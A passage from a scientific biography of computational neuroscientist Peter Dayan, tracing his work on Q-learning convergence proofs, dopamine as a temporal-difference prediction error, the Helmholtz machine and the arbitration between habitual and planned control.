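# Peter Dayan: a scientific biography

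## Cambridge and Edinburgh, 1983–1991: learning from delayed reward

Peter Dayan (born 25 August 1965) is a British computational neuroscientist who studies the brain using mathematical and computer models of what it computes and how. Most of his work concerns how an animal or a machine can use rewards and punishments to learn to choose well, even though they often arrive long after the choices that led to them. He began with theorems about learning algorithms and then moved to the brain. The dates of the posts below come from Academia Europaea's *Peter Dayan* and Leopoldina's *Curriculum Vitae Professor Dr Peter Dayan*.

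- 1983–1986: BA in mathematics, University of Cambridge
- 1988–1991: PhD, University of Edinburgh
- 1991–1993: postdoctoral fellow with Terry Sejnowski, Salk Institute, California
- 1993–1995: postdoctoral fellow with Geoff Hinton, University of Toronto
- 1995–1998: assistant professor of brain and cognitive science, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)
- 1998–2001: reader in computational neuroscience, University College London (UCL)
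- 2002–2018: professor at UCL and director of its Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, with leave at Uber AI Labs in 2017–2018
- since 2018: director, Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Tübingen
- since 2020: professor, University of Tübingen

Dayan's interest in machine intelligence began with early home computers and the challenge of writing programs that could simulate intelligence, according to Cyber Valley's *Interview with AI pioneer Peter Dayan about life and work*. As he was finishing at Cambridge, David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland published *Parallel Distributed Processing*. It became the central text of connectionism, the 1980s movement that explained thought in terms of networks of simple units that learn by changing their connections. Dayan told Cyber Valley that the book transformed how people thought about both the brain and artificial networks, and that he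 began the PhD after meeting some of the people involved. Academia Europaea's list has no entry for the two years between his degree and his doctorate.

### The Edinburgh doctorate

Sources differ on the subject of Dayan's PhD. Academia Europaea lists it as physics, while the Royal Society's *Professor Peter Dayan FRS* lists it as computational neuroscience, under David Willshaw. Most of the disagreement probably comes from a joint arrangement, since Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Edinburgh alumnus wins 2017 Brain Prize* (2017) names two supervisors, Willshaw in Informatics and Sir David Wallace in Physics. "Informatics" is a later label. According to the University of Edinburgh's *David Willshaw*, Willshaw joined the Centre for Cognitive Science in 1988, the year Dayan started, and a paper Dayan wrote as a student lists the addresses of both that centre and the physics department. "Cognitive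 science" would therefore also be a fair description of the PhD.

In the 189-page thesis *Reinforcing Connectionism: Learning the Statistical Way*, Dayan argued that connectionism's lasting contribution to cognitive science would be a renewed interest in learning, and that statistics could supply the theoretical foundation for learning, so no new one was needed. For any rule that changes the connections in a network, one can ask what quantity the rule estimates or maximises, and how well it does so when the data are noisy. Dayan asked this about two quite different kinds of learning.

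One was associative memory, the subject of Willshaw's own 1971 thesis. An associative memory stores pairs of patterns in the connections between two groups of model neurons, so that the first pattern of a pair brings back the second. All the pairs share the same connections, and each stored pair therefore adds noise to the recall of the others. Which rule for changing a connection gives the best ratio of signal to noise? Willshaw and Dayan (1990), in *Optimal Plasticity from Matrix Memories*, derived three candidates, the best of which is a covariance rule:

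change in connection = (input activity − its average) × (output activity − its average)

Suppose each neuron is active a tenth of the time, with activity 1 when active and 0 when silent. A connection then gains 0.81 when both its neurons are active and 0.01 when both are silent, and it loses 0.09 when only one is active. For unrelated neurons the gains and losses cancel on average, hence the paper's subtitle, *What Goes up Must Come Down*. The other two rules weaken a connection in only one of the two mismatched cases (input without output, or output without input), and neuroscientists had already proposed both as descriptions of real synapses. In *Optimising synaptic learning rules in linear associative memories*, Dayan and Willshaw (1991) showed that these two rules come arbitrarily close to the optimum when very few neurons are active at once. They also traced an apparent conflict with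 results popular among physicists to a difference in the underlying models.

The other kind was reinforcement learning, where Dayan started with a fairly small puzzle. A learner repeatedly picks one of two slot-machine arms, arm 1 with probability p and arm 0 otherwise. After each reward r, it shifts its preference by an amount proportional to (r − b)(y − p), where y is the number of the arm it picked and b is a baseline for comparison. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, had found in 1984 that setting b to the average recent reward sped up learning. The puzzle was why this helped, since Ronald Williams had then proved that b doesn't affect the average direction of learning. The term y − p averages to zero, so any constant multiple of it does too.

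Dayan's answer appeared in the proceedings of a 1990 summer school in San Diego, *Connectionist Models* (1991), edited by Touretzky, Elman and colleagues. The baseline affects the second-order term of the Taylor expansion but not the first, and Dayan found the best value for b by minimising that effect. This value weights each arm's average reward by the probability of picking the other arm. If the arms pay 0.8 and 0.6 on average and the learner picks the better one three times in four, Sutton's baseline is 0.75 and Dayan's is 0.65. In simulations of six such tasks, averaged over 500 runs, the best version of the new rule beat Sutton's, "although not by much". Williams had already reached the same formula by another route and put it aside. Dayan did part of this work at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, as a guest of Andrew Barto, Sutton's long-standing collaborator.

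### Value, temporal differences and Q-learning

In *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1992) described reinforcement learning as learning which action to take in each situation to get the most reward. He identified two features that set the subject apart, which are that the learner has to find good actions by trying them and that rewards can be delayed. Most choices worth studying don't bring an immediate reward the way a slot machine does.

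The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state x takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state y. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on x and a. The value of a state, V(x), is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. A reward s steps away is multiplied by γ^s, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

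If the agent knew all the probabilities, it could calculate the values by dynamic programming, a technique from the 1950s. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in general form in 1988, does without that knowledge. After each step the agent corrects its old prediction towards the reward it has just received plus its next prediction:

V(x) ← V(x) + α [r + γV(y) − V(x)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, which was very important in Dayan's later work on dopamine.

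This rule makes predictions but does not choose actions. Chris Watkins took that step, as he recounts in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*. He was working at Philips Research Labs in 1987 when Sutton, at a workshop in California, gave him a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson on learning to balance a pole. The algorithm worked, but Watkins could see no theory behind it. He found the theory in the company library, in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming. The textbook assumed a fully known world, so Watkins asked what an animal could learn without knowing the structure of its world. The resulting Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), introduced Q-learning.

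In Q-learning the agent keeps a number Q(x, a) for every action in every state: the discounted reward it expects if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates one entry:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γV(y)], where V(y) is the largest of the Q-values in state y

It needs no model of the world. Once the numbers are right, acting well only requires picking the action with the largest Q.

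A small example shows how a late reward reaches an early choice. At the start, an agent can *take* two coins, which ends the game, or *walk* to a second room, which earns nothing. In the second room it can only *open* a box, which pays ten coins and also ends the game. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every Q-value begin at zero. In each round the agent plays the game twice, first taking the coins, then walking and opening the box.

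| After round | Q(start, take) | Q(start, walk) | Q(room, open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| in the limit | 2 | 9 | 10 |

In round 1, the ten coins raise only the value of opening the box. In round 2, walking leads to a room that now has a value of 5, so the value of walking rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 and exceeds that of taking the coins. The effect of the reward has moved back one step, and in a longer chain it would keep moving back at least one step per round.

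### The convergence proofs of 1992

The numbers settle down in a toy example, but they might not always do so. The agent corrects guesses with other guesses, so it is not obvious that the errors shrink. In 1992, a special issue of *Machine Learning* included two papers on this question, one by Dayan alone and one by Watkins and Dayan.

Dayan's own paper dealt with TD(λ), Sutton's family of temporal-difference methods, in which a prediction error also corrects the predictions made on earlier steps. The correction is multiplied by λ, as well as by the discount, for each step back. With λ = 0, only the latest prediction changes. In the example, an agent that walks and opens for the first time would learn nothing about the value of the starting point if λ = 0, but would raise its estimate from 0 to 2.25 if λ = 0.5. Sutton had proved that TD(0) converges "in the mean", meaning that the predictions,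 averaged over all possible runs, approach the true values. Dayan extended the proof to any λ, a result already in the thesis. Convergence in the mean is a fairly weak guarantee, since a single run can keep fluctuating around the right answer. Dayan also noticed that Q-learning with a table reduces to TD(0) if each state offers only one action, so anything proved about Q-learning also holds for TD(0).

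Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved a stronger result in *Q-Learning*. Under four main conditions, every Q-value in a single run converges to its correct value with probability 1.

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1.
- The agent stores its Q-values in a look-up table, with a separate entry for each state and action.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
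- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

The example shows why the third condition matters. After round 1, taking the coins has a value of 1 and walking a value of 0. An agent that always picked the larger number would take two coins for ever and never find out about the ten. Watkins and Dayan conceded that trying every action endlessly is a strong requirement, but pointed out that in a random world no method could guarantee an optimal policy with a weaker one.

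The sequence ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on meets the condition on learning rates. Its sum grows without limit, so the agent can always recover from a bad start, while its squares add up to only about 0.64, so the effect of chance eventually dies away. A fixed rate of 0.5 does not meet the condition, because its squares add up without limit. It did no harm in the example only because nothing there was random.

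In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each step of the agent's experience on a card, with the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate. The cards are stacked in order on top of a bottom card that holds the initial Q-values, and the deck defines a game. To take action a in state x, a player goes down from the top, throwing cards away, until one matches x and a. The player then flips a biased coin that lands heads with probability α, the learning rate on that card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state written there, with only the cards below still in play. On tails, the player keeps searching down the deck. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial Q-value for x and a and stops.

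The first half of the argument is that the best achievable score in this game exactly equals the current Q-value. In the example after round 2, a player who chooses "walk" finds the round 2 card and has a half chance of moving to the second room. The only "open" card still in play there is the one from round 1, which has a half chance of yielding a reward of ten. With the discount, the expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.25, which matches the table. Tails leads to the round 1 "walk" card, which has no "open" card beneath it, so it adds nothing. The second half uses the learning-rate condition to show that, as the deck grows, the game's rewards and transitions come to match those of the real world. The optimal values of the game must then approach those of the world.

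Watkins devised Q-learning, and he and Dayan jointly proved that it converges. Accounts of the proof differ a little in emphasis. The 1992 paper presents it as a detailed version of one Watkins had outlined in his thesis. Watkins's later account on Royal Holloway's site gives Dayan a larger part: Dayan, then a graduate student, contacted him to point out that the outline did not establish convergence with probability 1, and their joint paper corrected this. The later account seems the better guide to who did what, since Watkins had no reason to exaggerate a co-author's share. In his introduction to the special issue, Sutton called the result the first complete proof and a landmark in the theory. The result has held up, and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved the convergence of Q-learning again by a different route, in a form that the proof-checking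 program Lean can verify.

Most modern uses of Q-learning break the second condition, the look-up table. A table needs an entry for every state, which is unworkable for a video game or a robot, so engineers replace it with a neural network that computes Q-values from features of the state. Unlike correcting a table entry, correcting the network's value for one state also changes its values for others, perhaps including those the next correction will rely on, so errors can compound. Watkins and Dayan stated explicitly that their theorem assumes a table, and that Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without one.

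*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 1995 example by Leemon Baird in which the weights grow without bound, even though it has only six states and uses a linear formula instead of a network. Researchers usually attribute such divergence to a "deadly triad" of approximate values, corrections based on the agent's own estimates, and learning about one way of behaving from data gathered under another. Q-learning with a network has all three. The survey treats any two as safe together, though *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which training diverged even without the third. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (2025) proves that the weights stay within a bounded region in a linear setting where the agent's current weights shape what it tries next. This does not guarantee that they reach the right answer, and *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic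 Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes the general behaviour of Q-learning with approximation as not fully understood.

In practice, the deep Q-network, Google DeepMind's program for learning to play Atari games, steadies its learning with two devices named in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One is a target network, a slowly changing copy used to compute the corrections. The other is experience replay, which stores past steps so that the program can learn from them repeatedly. Long-Ji Lin had tested the reuse of experience in the same 1992 special issue. Watkins and Dayan discussed it too, describing it as putting old cards back into the deck. They observed that an agent that replayed its cards endlessly would arrive at the best policy for a world exactly like its sample of experience, as if it had built a model from that sample and planned with it.

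## Salk, Toronto and MIT, 1991–1998: prediction errors and learned models

In 1991 Dayan joined Terry Sejnowski's Computational Neurobiology Laboratory at the Salk Institute in La Jolla, California. Sutton and Barto had based temporal-difference learning partly on experiments on animals, and the laboratory was well placed to look for it in the brain. Dayan and Sejnowski also settled a question left over from Edinburgh, proving in 1994 that TD(λ) converges with probability 1 and not just in the mean. Dayan did most of his work on the brain in these years with Read Montague, another member of the laboratory.

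### A broadcast signal for learning

Many models of learning in the brain relied on Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. The trouble is that a great many neurons are active together at any moment, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with what the animal needs to learn. In 1992 Montague, Dayan and colleagues, in *Using Aperiodic Reinforcement for Directed Self-Organization During Development*, proposed that neuromodulators pick out the correlations that matter. Neuromodulators are brain chemicals, such as dopamine and serotonin, that change how neurons respond to other signals. Small clusters of cells deep in the brain deliver them to very large areas. So few cells can't send detailed instructions to so many targets, but they could broadcast a single number. In the model that number is the temporal-difference prediction error,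 which multiplies Hebb's rule:

change in connection = α × input activity × output activity × [r + V(next) − V(now)]

Learning therefore stops once the predictions are right. The first application was a model of how a young animal might learn to control its eyes. In the simulation, any eye movement counts as a reward. If the connections to the eye muscles start out unbalanced, the eye swings into a corner and gets stuck. The neurons driving the muscles keep predicting movement, but none occurs, and the resulting negative errors weaken the connections until they balance and the eye can move freely. The model then predicts its own eye movements perfectly, so they no longer cause learning, which comes instead from a rarer event, the eye landing on a target.

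A year later Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski applied the same idea to bees in *Foraging in an Uncertain Environment Using Predictive Hebbian Learning*. Other researchers had already found a single neuron in the honeybee that branches through the whole brain and fires in response to sugar, and whose activation can replace sugar in training. The paper modelled behaviour that Leslie Real had observed in bumblebees. In his experiments, every blue artificial flower held 2 microlitres of nectar, while a third of the yellow ones held 6 and the rest were empty. Both colours held the same amount on average, but the real bees made 85% of their visits to blue flowers and the model bees made 83%. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the figure for blue fell to 23% in the real bees and 20% in the model.

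The model avoids the risky yellow flowers for two reasons. Its response to nectar levels off, so 6 microlitres count for less than three times as much as 2. It also relies mainly on the last few flowers visited, and two in three yellow flowers are empty. The model fits the data well, but Montague and colleagues could adjust the speed of forgetting to improve the fit, and they left out how a bee flies and steers.

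### Schultz's recordings

The evidence that made the theory famous came from Wolfram Schultz, who recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. Patients with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine and have trouble moving, so the early studies looked for signals related to movement, as the neuroscientist Ali Mohebi recalls in *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role* (Middlebrooks, 2024). But the timing of the cells' firing did not match movement. In one experiment with Ranulfo Romo, monkeys reached into a covered box. More than 80% of the neurons fired when the hand touched food, but not during the reach or when the hand found the box empty or touched a bare wire.

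When the opening of the box's door regularly announced the food, 77% of the neurons fired at the door and no longer responded to the food, which the monkey still took and ate. A cell that simply registered reward would have kept responding to the food. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, showed that a temporal-difference error would shift from the food to the door, as the neurons' response did.

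In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague reduced the argument to three cases of a task in which a light comes on and a monkey receives a drop of fruit juice about a second later. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the value is 0 before the light, because the monkey can't tell when it will come on. After training, the value is 1 from the light until the juice is due, and 0 afterwards. The prediction error is the reward plus the new value minus the old value.

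| Case | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | no light | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | burst at the juice |
| Predicted juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | burst at the light, no change at the juice |
| Predicted juice omitted | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | burst at the light, then a dip below the normal rate |

The omitted juice is the most telling case, because the neuron falls quiet when the juice is due even though nothing happens in the outside world at that moment. Its activity must therefore depend on a prediction of when the juice should come. The same arithmetic explains blocking, a much older finding in psychology. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the food is fully predicted and the error is 0.

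Some monkeys saw two lights before the juice. When the second light always followed the first by exactly one second, the neurons fired only at the first. When the delay varied at random, they fired at both. The 1996 model does the same, because with a varying delay the first light predicts that a second is coming but not exactly when.

The model was less accurate when the time of the reward changed. It predicted a burst at the new time and a dip at the old one. Schultz and Jeffrey Hollerman found the burst when juice came half a second early or late, but they saw the dip only when it was late. After early juice the monkey apparently stopped expecting any more, whereas the model still predicted juice at the usual time. Montague and colleagues had warned that the dip depended on an assumption about timing. Their model gave the light a separate connection for every time step after it appeared,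 and Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain does this.

Several people deserve credit for the theory. Schultz and his co-workers supplied the recordings, and Sutton and Barto supplied the algorithm. FENS's *The Brain Prize 2017 winners announced* (2017) credits Dayan with realising, while at Salk, that the recordings match a reward prediction error, but he published the idea jointly from the start. Steven Quartz was first author of a 1992 conference abstract on it, and Montague was first author of the 1992, 1993 and 1996 papers. James Houk, James Adams and Barto published a similar interpretation in 1995. In the same year Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague pointed out in *Predictive Hebbian Learning* that the signal is so useful because an animal can use the same number both to correct its predictions and to judge whether its last action turned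 out better than average.

### Looking forwards or backwards

The most serious challenge came 25 years later from the laboratory of Vijay Namboodiri at the University of California, San Francisco. A temporal-difference learner asks how much reward will follow a cue. An animal could instead wait until a reward arrives and ask what came before it. The answers can be very different. If a tone precedes every reward, but only one tone in ten leads to a reward, the forward association is 10% and the backward one 100%. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, built a model called ANCCR (for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations") that learns the backward association and converts it into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

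P(reward follows cue) = P(cue preceded reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

In the ANCCR model, dopamine signals that an event has occurred whose cause is worth learning. The model also reproduces many of the classic findings, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions. In the simplest, mice with no experience of the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops should be the most surprising, so a prediction error should start high and then fall slightly. Dopamine release instead rose with experience in every mouse. In another test, the experimenters stopped rewarding a cue, but it still triggered a dopamine response long after the mice had stopped licking in anticipation.

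Defenders of the older theory replied that Jeong and colleagues had refuted only simple versions of it. As a commentary in The Transmitter pointed out, temporal-difference learning is a broad class of models, and their predictions depend heavily on what the animal treats as a "state". *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment in which mice received extra rewards between trials. Licking and the dopamine response to the original cue both declined when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different cue preceded them. A backward-looking account has trouble explaining this difference, because the original cue precedes a smaller share of all rewards in both conditions. A temporal-difference model can explain it if the gap between trials has a value. Uncued rewards raise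 that value, so the original cue is a smaller improvement on what came before. An accompanying commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted the result as reaffirming the prediction-error theory.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence that the brain might calculate the error with a circuit that needs only two types of neuron, according to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Dopamine neurons compute the temporal difference from the input of one class of cells in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions.

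Namboodiri's group answered with two results in early 2026. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice on identical pairs of tone and sugar water with different gaps between them. The mice needed 94 pairings to learn with gaps of one minute but only 8.8 with gaps of ten minutes, so the total time was about an hour and a half either way. ANCCR predicts this because it updates the backward association only when a reward arrives and has to weight each update by the time since the last reward. The temporal-difference model they tested needed more total time when the gaps were longer. Scaling its learning rate by hand brought it roughly into line with the mice's behaviour, but it still learned too slowly at long gaps and did not reproduce the level at which the dopamine response to the tone settled.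 The rule of constant total time is less accurate with gaps of an hour, where it predicts learning in 1.3 pairings and the mice took 3.6.

In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in mice that had learned that either of two tones could bring sugar water. If the experimenters then played tone A without reward for a while, the mice stopped responding to it, but they relearned it within a few trials once the rewards came back, so the memory had survived. Giving the mice rewards after tone B during this period, or even days later, erased the memory. The mice then relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and some never relearned it. On the backward-looking account, each reward that arrives without tone A weakens the memory that tone A comes before rewards. Temporal-difference models that explain the surviving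 memory by a change of context don't predict that later rewards would erase it.

The dispute is still open. The three cases of 1997 are secure, and both theories explain them. Each side can also point to at least one result that the other's published models handle badly. The prediction-error theory remains the standard one. Namboodiri, who still teaches it to students ahead of his own, told Middlebrooks that it is "easily the most successful theory" of its kind. But defending it now depends on choosing the right states for each experiment, which makes it harder to refute than the version Dayan helped to write. Its weak point is how the brain represents time, as Schultz and colleagues themselves recognised.

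### The successor representation

While at Salk, Dayan also published a paper of his own, *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993), on a problem that the convergence proofs had left aside. A learner that can't keep a separate table entry for every state has to generalise, so it needs a way to judge which states are similar. Physical distance is a poor guide, since two spots on either side of a wall may be a long walk apart. Dayan proposed treating states as similar if they lead to similar futures.

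The successor representation describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every other state from there, with later visits counting for less. If M(x, y) is that discounted number of visits to y starting from x, and R(y) is the reward in y, then:

V(x) = sum over all states y of M(x, y) × R(y)

Suppose an agent always walks through rooms A, B and C in that order, with a discount factor of 0.9. Starting from A, its expected discounted visits to the three rooms, stored in M, are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Ten coins in room C give A a value of 8.1. If someone moves the coins to room B, the agent only has to change the rewards, R, and the value of A immediately becomes 9. Ordinary temporal-difference learning would need several more walks to learn the new value. The agent can learn M with the temporal-difference rule itself, by treating each visit to a state as if it were a reward. But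 M depends on the agent's route and the building's layout, so the agent has to learn it again if a door closes or it starts to take a different route.

### Toronto: the Helmholtz machine

In 1993 Dayan moved to the University of Toronto to work with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the leaders of connectionism. There he turned to learning without rewards. An animal that only observes the world receives images and sounds, but no labels for their causes. One way to learn from such data is to build a generative model, which captures the hidden causes of the data by learning to produce similar data.

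A generative model can easily produce an image from a set of causes, but inferring the causes from an image is hard because the number of possible combinations doubles with every additional cause. Dayan, Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel addressed this in *The Helmholtz Machine* (1995) by training a second network to guess the causes. They named the machine after Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century scientist who described perception as unconscious inference. *The Wake-Sleep Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks*, published the same year by Hinton, Dayan, Brendan Frey and Neal, described a simple way to train it.

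The machine has several layers of units, each either on (1) or off (0). The bottom layer holds the data and the layers above hold the hidden causes. Recognition connections run upwards and give the probability that each cause is present, while generative connections run downwards and give the probability that each unit in the layer below is on. Training alternates between two phases.

In the wake phase, the machine receives a real example. The recognition network picks a set of causes, layer by layer, by flipping a biased coin for each unit. The algorithm then treats those causes as correct and adjusts the generative connections so that they would be more likely to reproduce the example:

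change in generative connection = ε × activity above × (activity below − predicted probability below)

In the sleep phase there are no real data. The generative network picks causes at random from the top down and produces an invented example. Since the machine knows which causes it used, it can train the recognition connections to recover them:

change in recognition connection = ε × activity below × (activity above − predicted probability above)

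Here ε is a small learning rate. In each phase, one network supplies the correct answers for training the other, and each connection needs only information from the two units it joins. This made the algorithm a more plausible model of the brain than backpropagation, the usual method for training networks, which has to carry detailed error signals backwards through all the layers.

The method is only approximate, as a small example shows. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each occur on one day in ten, independently, and that the lawn is wet if at least one of them does. On a wet day, the chance of rain is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and the chance that the sprinkler ran is the same. But on wet days the two causes are no longer independent. Both occur on only 5% of those days, and at least one always occurs. A recognition network that samples each cause separately can't represent this dependence.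 After the sleep phase, it can at best give each cause a probability of 53%, so for a wet lawn it samples both causes 28% of the time and neither 22% of the time. The next wake phase trains the generative network on these samples as if they were correct, so it starts to learn that the lawn can be wet when neither cause has occurred.

Another problem is that the two phases have different objectives. The wake phase reduces the sum of two terms, the improbability of the data under the model and a penalty for the recognition network's inaccuracy. The sleep phase measures that inaccuracy in the opposite direction, and on examples generated by the model instead of real ones. Early in training, these examples look nothing like real data, so the recognition network learns from the wrong data. The two phases together are therefore not guaranteed to reduce the wake phase's objective. The algorithm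 still worked well enough to learn a generative model of handwritten digits. Variational autoencoders, introduced in 2013, keep both networks but train them on real data to reduce a single shared objective.

### MIT: how predictions combine

Dayan became an assistant professor at MIT in 1995, and the dopamine papers of 1996 and 1997 list MIT as his affiliation. Those papers rely on temporal-difference learning, which assumes that when an animal sees a light and hears a tone together, it adds up what each of them predicts. Soon afterwards, Dayan and Long argued in *Statistical Models of Conditioning* that animals don't do this.

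Their main evidence was an experiment by Peter Holland on "downwards unblocking". An animal first learns that a light leads to two rewards, a few seconds apart. The experimenter then adds a tone and drops the second reward. If each reward is worth 1, the light predicts 2 and the animal gets 1, so the error is −1. If the light and the tone share the correction equally, the light falls to 1.5 and the tone to −0.5, so the tone should become a sign of missing reward. It did when the two rewards had been close together, but when they had been further apart, the animals treated the tone as a sign that reward was coming. Dayan and Long concluded that the temporal-difference rule, in its additive form, "is incorrect as a model of reward learning".

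Some psychologists had already abandoned the combined prediction and proposed that animals learn about each stimulus separately, at a rate that depends on how much attention it attracts. This can explain Holland's result, but it doesn't specify what the animal should expect when two stimuli predict different rewards. Dayan and Long wanted a rule that was also statistically sound. They first tried a model in which each stimulus has to predict the whole reward by itself. This model can explain downwards unblocking but not a tone that cancels a light's prediction, because a value learned separately for each stimulus would never become negative.

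The model they settled on averages the stimuli's predictions, weighted by reliability, instead of adding them. If the light predicts 2 and the tone predicts 1, and the light is three times as reliable, the additive model gives 3 and the new one gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75. Prediction errors still drive learning, but the animal learns faster about a stimulus when it is less certain what that stimulus predicts. In Holland's experiment, the surprise of the missing reward makes the tone open to learning, and the tone can then take over part of the prediction of the reward that still arrives. In simulations, the tone's final value was negative for short gaps between the rewards and positive for long ones, as in the animals.

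Dayan and Long kept the older theory's prediction error but made the learning rate, which the modeller had previously chosen, depend on the animal's uncertainty. They acknowledged that they had not derived their rule for updating that uncertainty from first principles. Doing so would have required a model of how the animal expects the world to change.

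## University College London, 1998–2017: the Gatsby Unit, habit and planning

Dayan moved to University College London in 1998 to help start the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, an institute for theorists who would work alongside UCL's experimental groups. That January, Hinde (1998) reported in *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* that the Gatsby Foundation, one of the Sainsbury family's charitable trusts, was giving £10 million, and that the unit had already recruited Geoffrey Hinton as its head, along with Dayan from MIT, Zoubin Ghahramani from Toronto and Li Zhaoping from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

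When the unit opened, Times Higher Education reported that it would employ 100 scientists and that the £10 million would last ten years. That comes to £10,000 a year for each scientist, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* describes a much smaller unit, with five faculty members, about ten postdoctoral researchers, about fifteen students and five support staff. The funder's figures are higher, at about 50 people in the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* and 60 in the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuroscience*.

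Hinton soon went back to Toronto, and Dayan became director in 2002. The unit's teaching centres on a four-year PhD programme that combines computational neuroscience with machine learning, as Dayan's own work does. In 2015 the unit moved into the new Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, where its theorists work among experimental laboratories.

Some of Dayan's CVs end the directorship in 2017, while one lists the London post until 2018. The difference is probably due to Dayan's leave at Uber AI Labs, which began in 2017. Dayan would have stopped running the unit then but kept the UCL post until moving to Tübingen. In March 2017, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Peter Dayan wins world's biggest prize for neuroscience* (2017) still listed Dayan as director, so the directorship ended after that.

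In the unit's early years, Dayan also wrote the textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2001) with Larry Abbott, a physicist who had moved into neuroscience. It begins with how neurons encode information, then covers models of single cells and circuits, and ends with learning, including reinforcement learning and the generative models Dayan had worked on in Toronto. The Cognitive Science Society's *David E. Rumelhart Prize* describes it as a leading textbook in the field.

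### When rats stop wanting the food

Temporal-difference learning and Q-learning store values that represent how much reward to expect, but not what the reward is. An animal that relied only on these values would keep working for a food it no longer wanted, as rats sometimes do.

Psychologists study this with devaluation experiments. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray, known as the magazine, to collect a pellet. The experimenters then reduce the value of the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. When they give the rat the lever again, they deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. After moderate training, rats press much less than before. After extensive training they keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

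Habits seem not to form in two circumstances. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. The last action before the reward, entering the food magazine, also remains sensitive, although the evidence for this is thinner. In the main experiment, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled three groups of rats.

Brain damage can make rats rely more or less on habit. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, or to its dopamine supply, learn the task fairly normally but never form the habit. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, has the opposite effect, and even moderately trained rats press for food they don't want.

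Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained these results by proposing that the brain uses two kinds of reinforcement learning in parallel. Model-free control looks up stored values, as in Q-learning. Model-based control, or planning, uses a learned model of the task to work out the consequences of each action step by step. They assigned model-free control to the dorsolateral striatum and planning to the prefrontal cortex, as the lesion results suggested.

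They argued that a brain needs both planning and habit because each is more accurate in different circumstances. Planning makes better use of limited experience. In the earlier example of the agent choosing between two coins and a walk to the box, Q-learning had raised the value of walking to only 6.19 after four rounds, when the correct value was 9. A planner that had seen each step once could have worked out the 9 immediately. Looking up a stored value, as habit does, avoids a different source of error. Searching through many possible futures takes effort, so a brain that plans has to take short cuts, which add some error at every step.

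### The less uncertain system decides

In the model, each system estimates the value of an action and also how uncertain that estimate is. The rule is then simple:

value used = planned value, if its variance is smaller; otherwise the stored value

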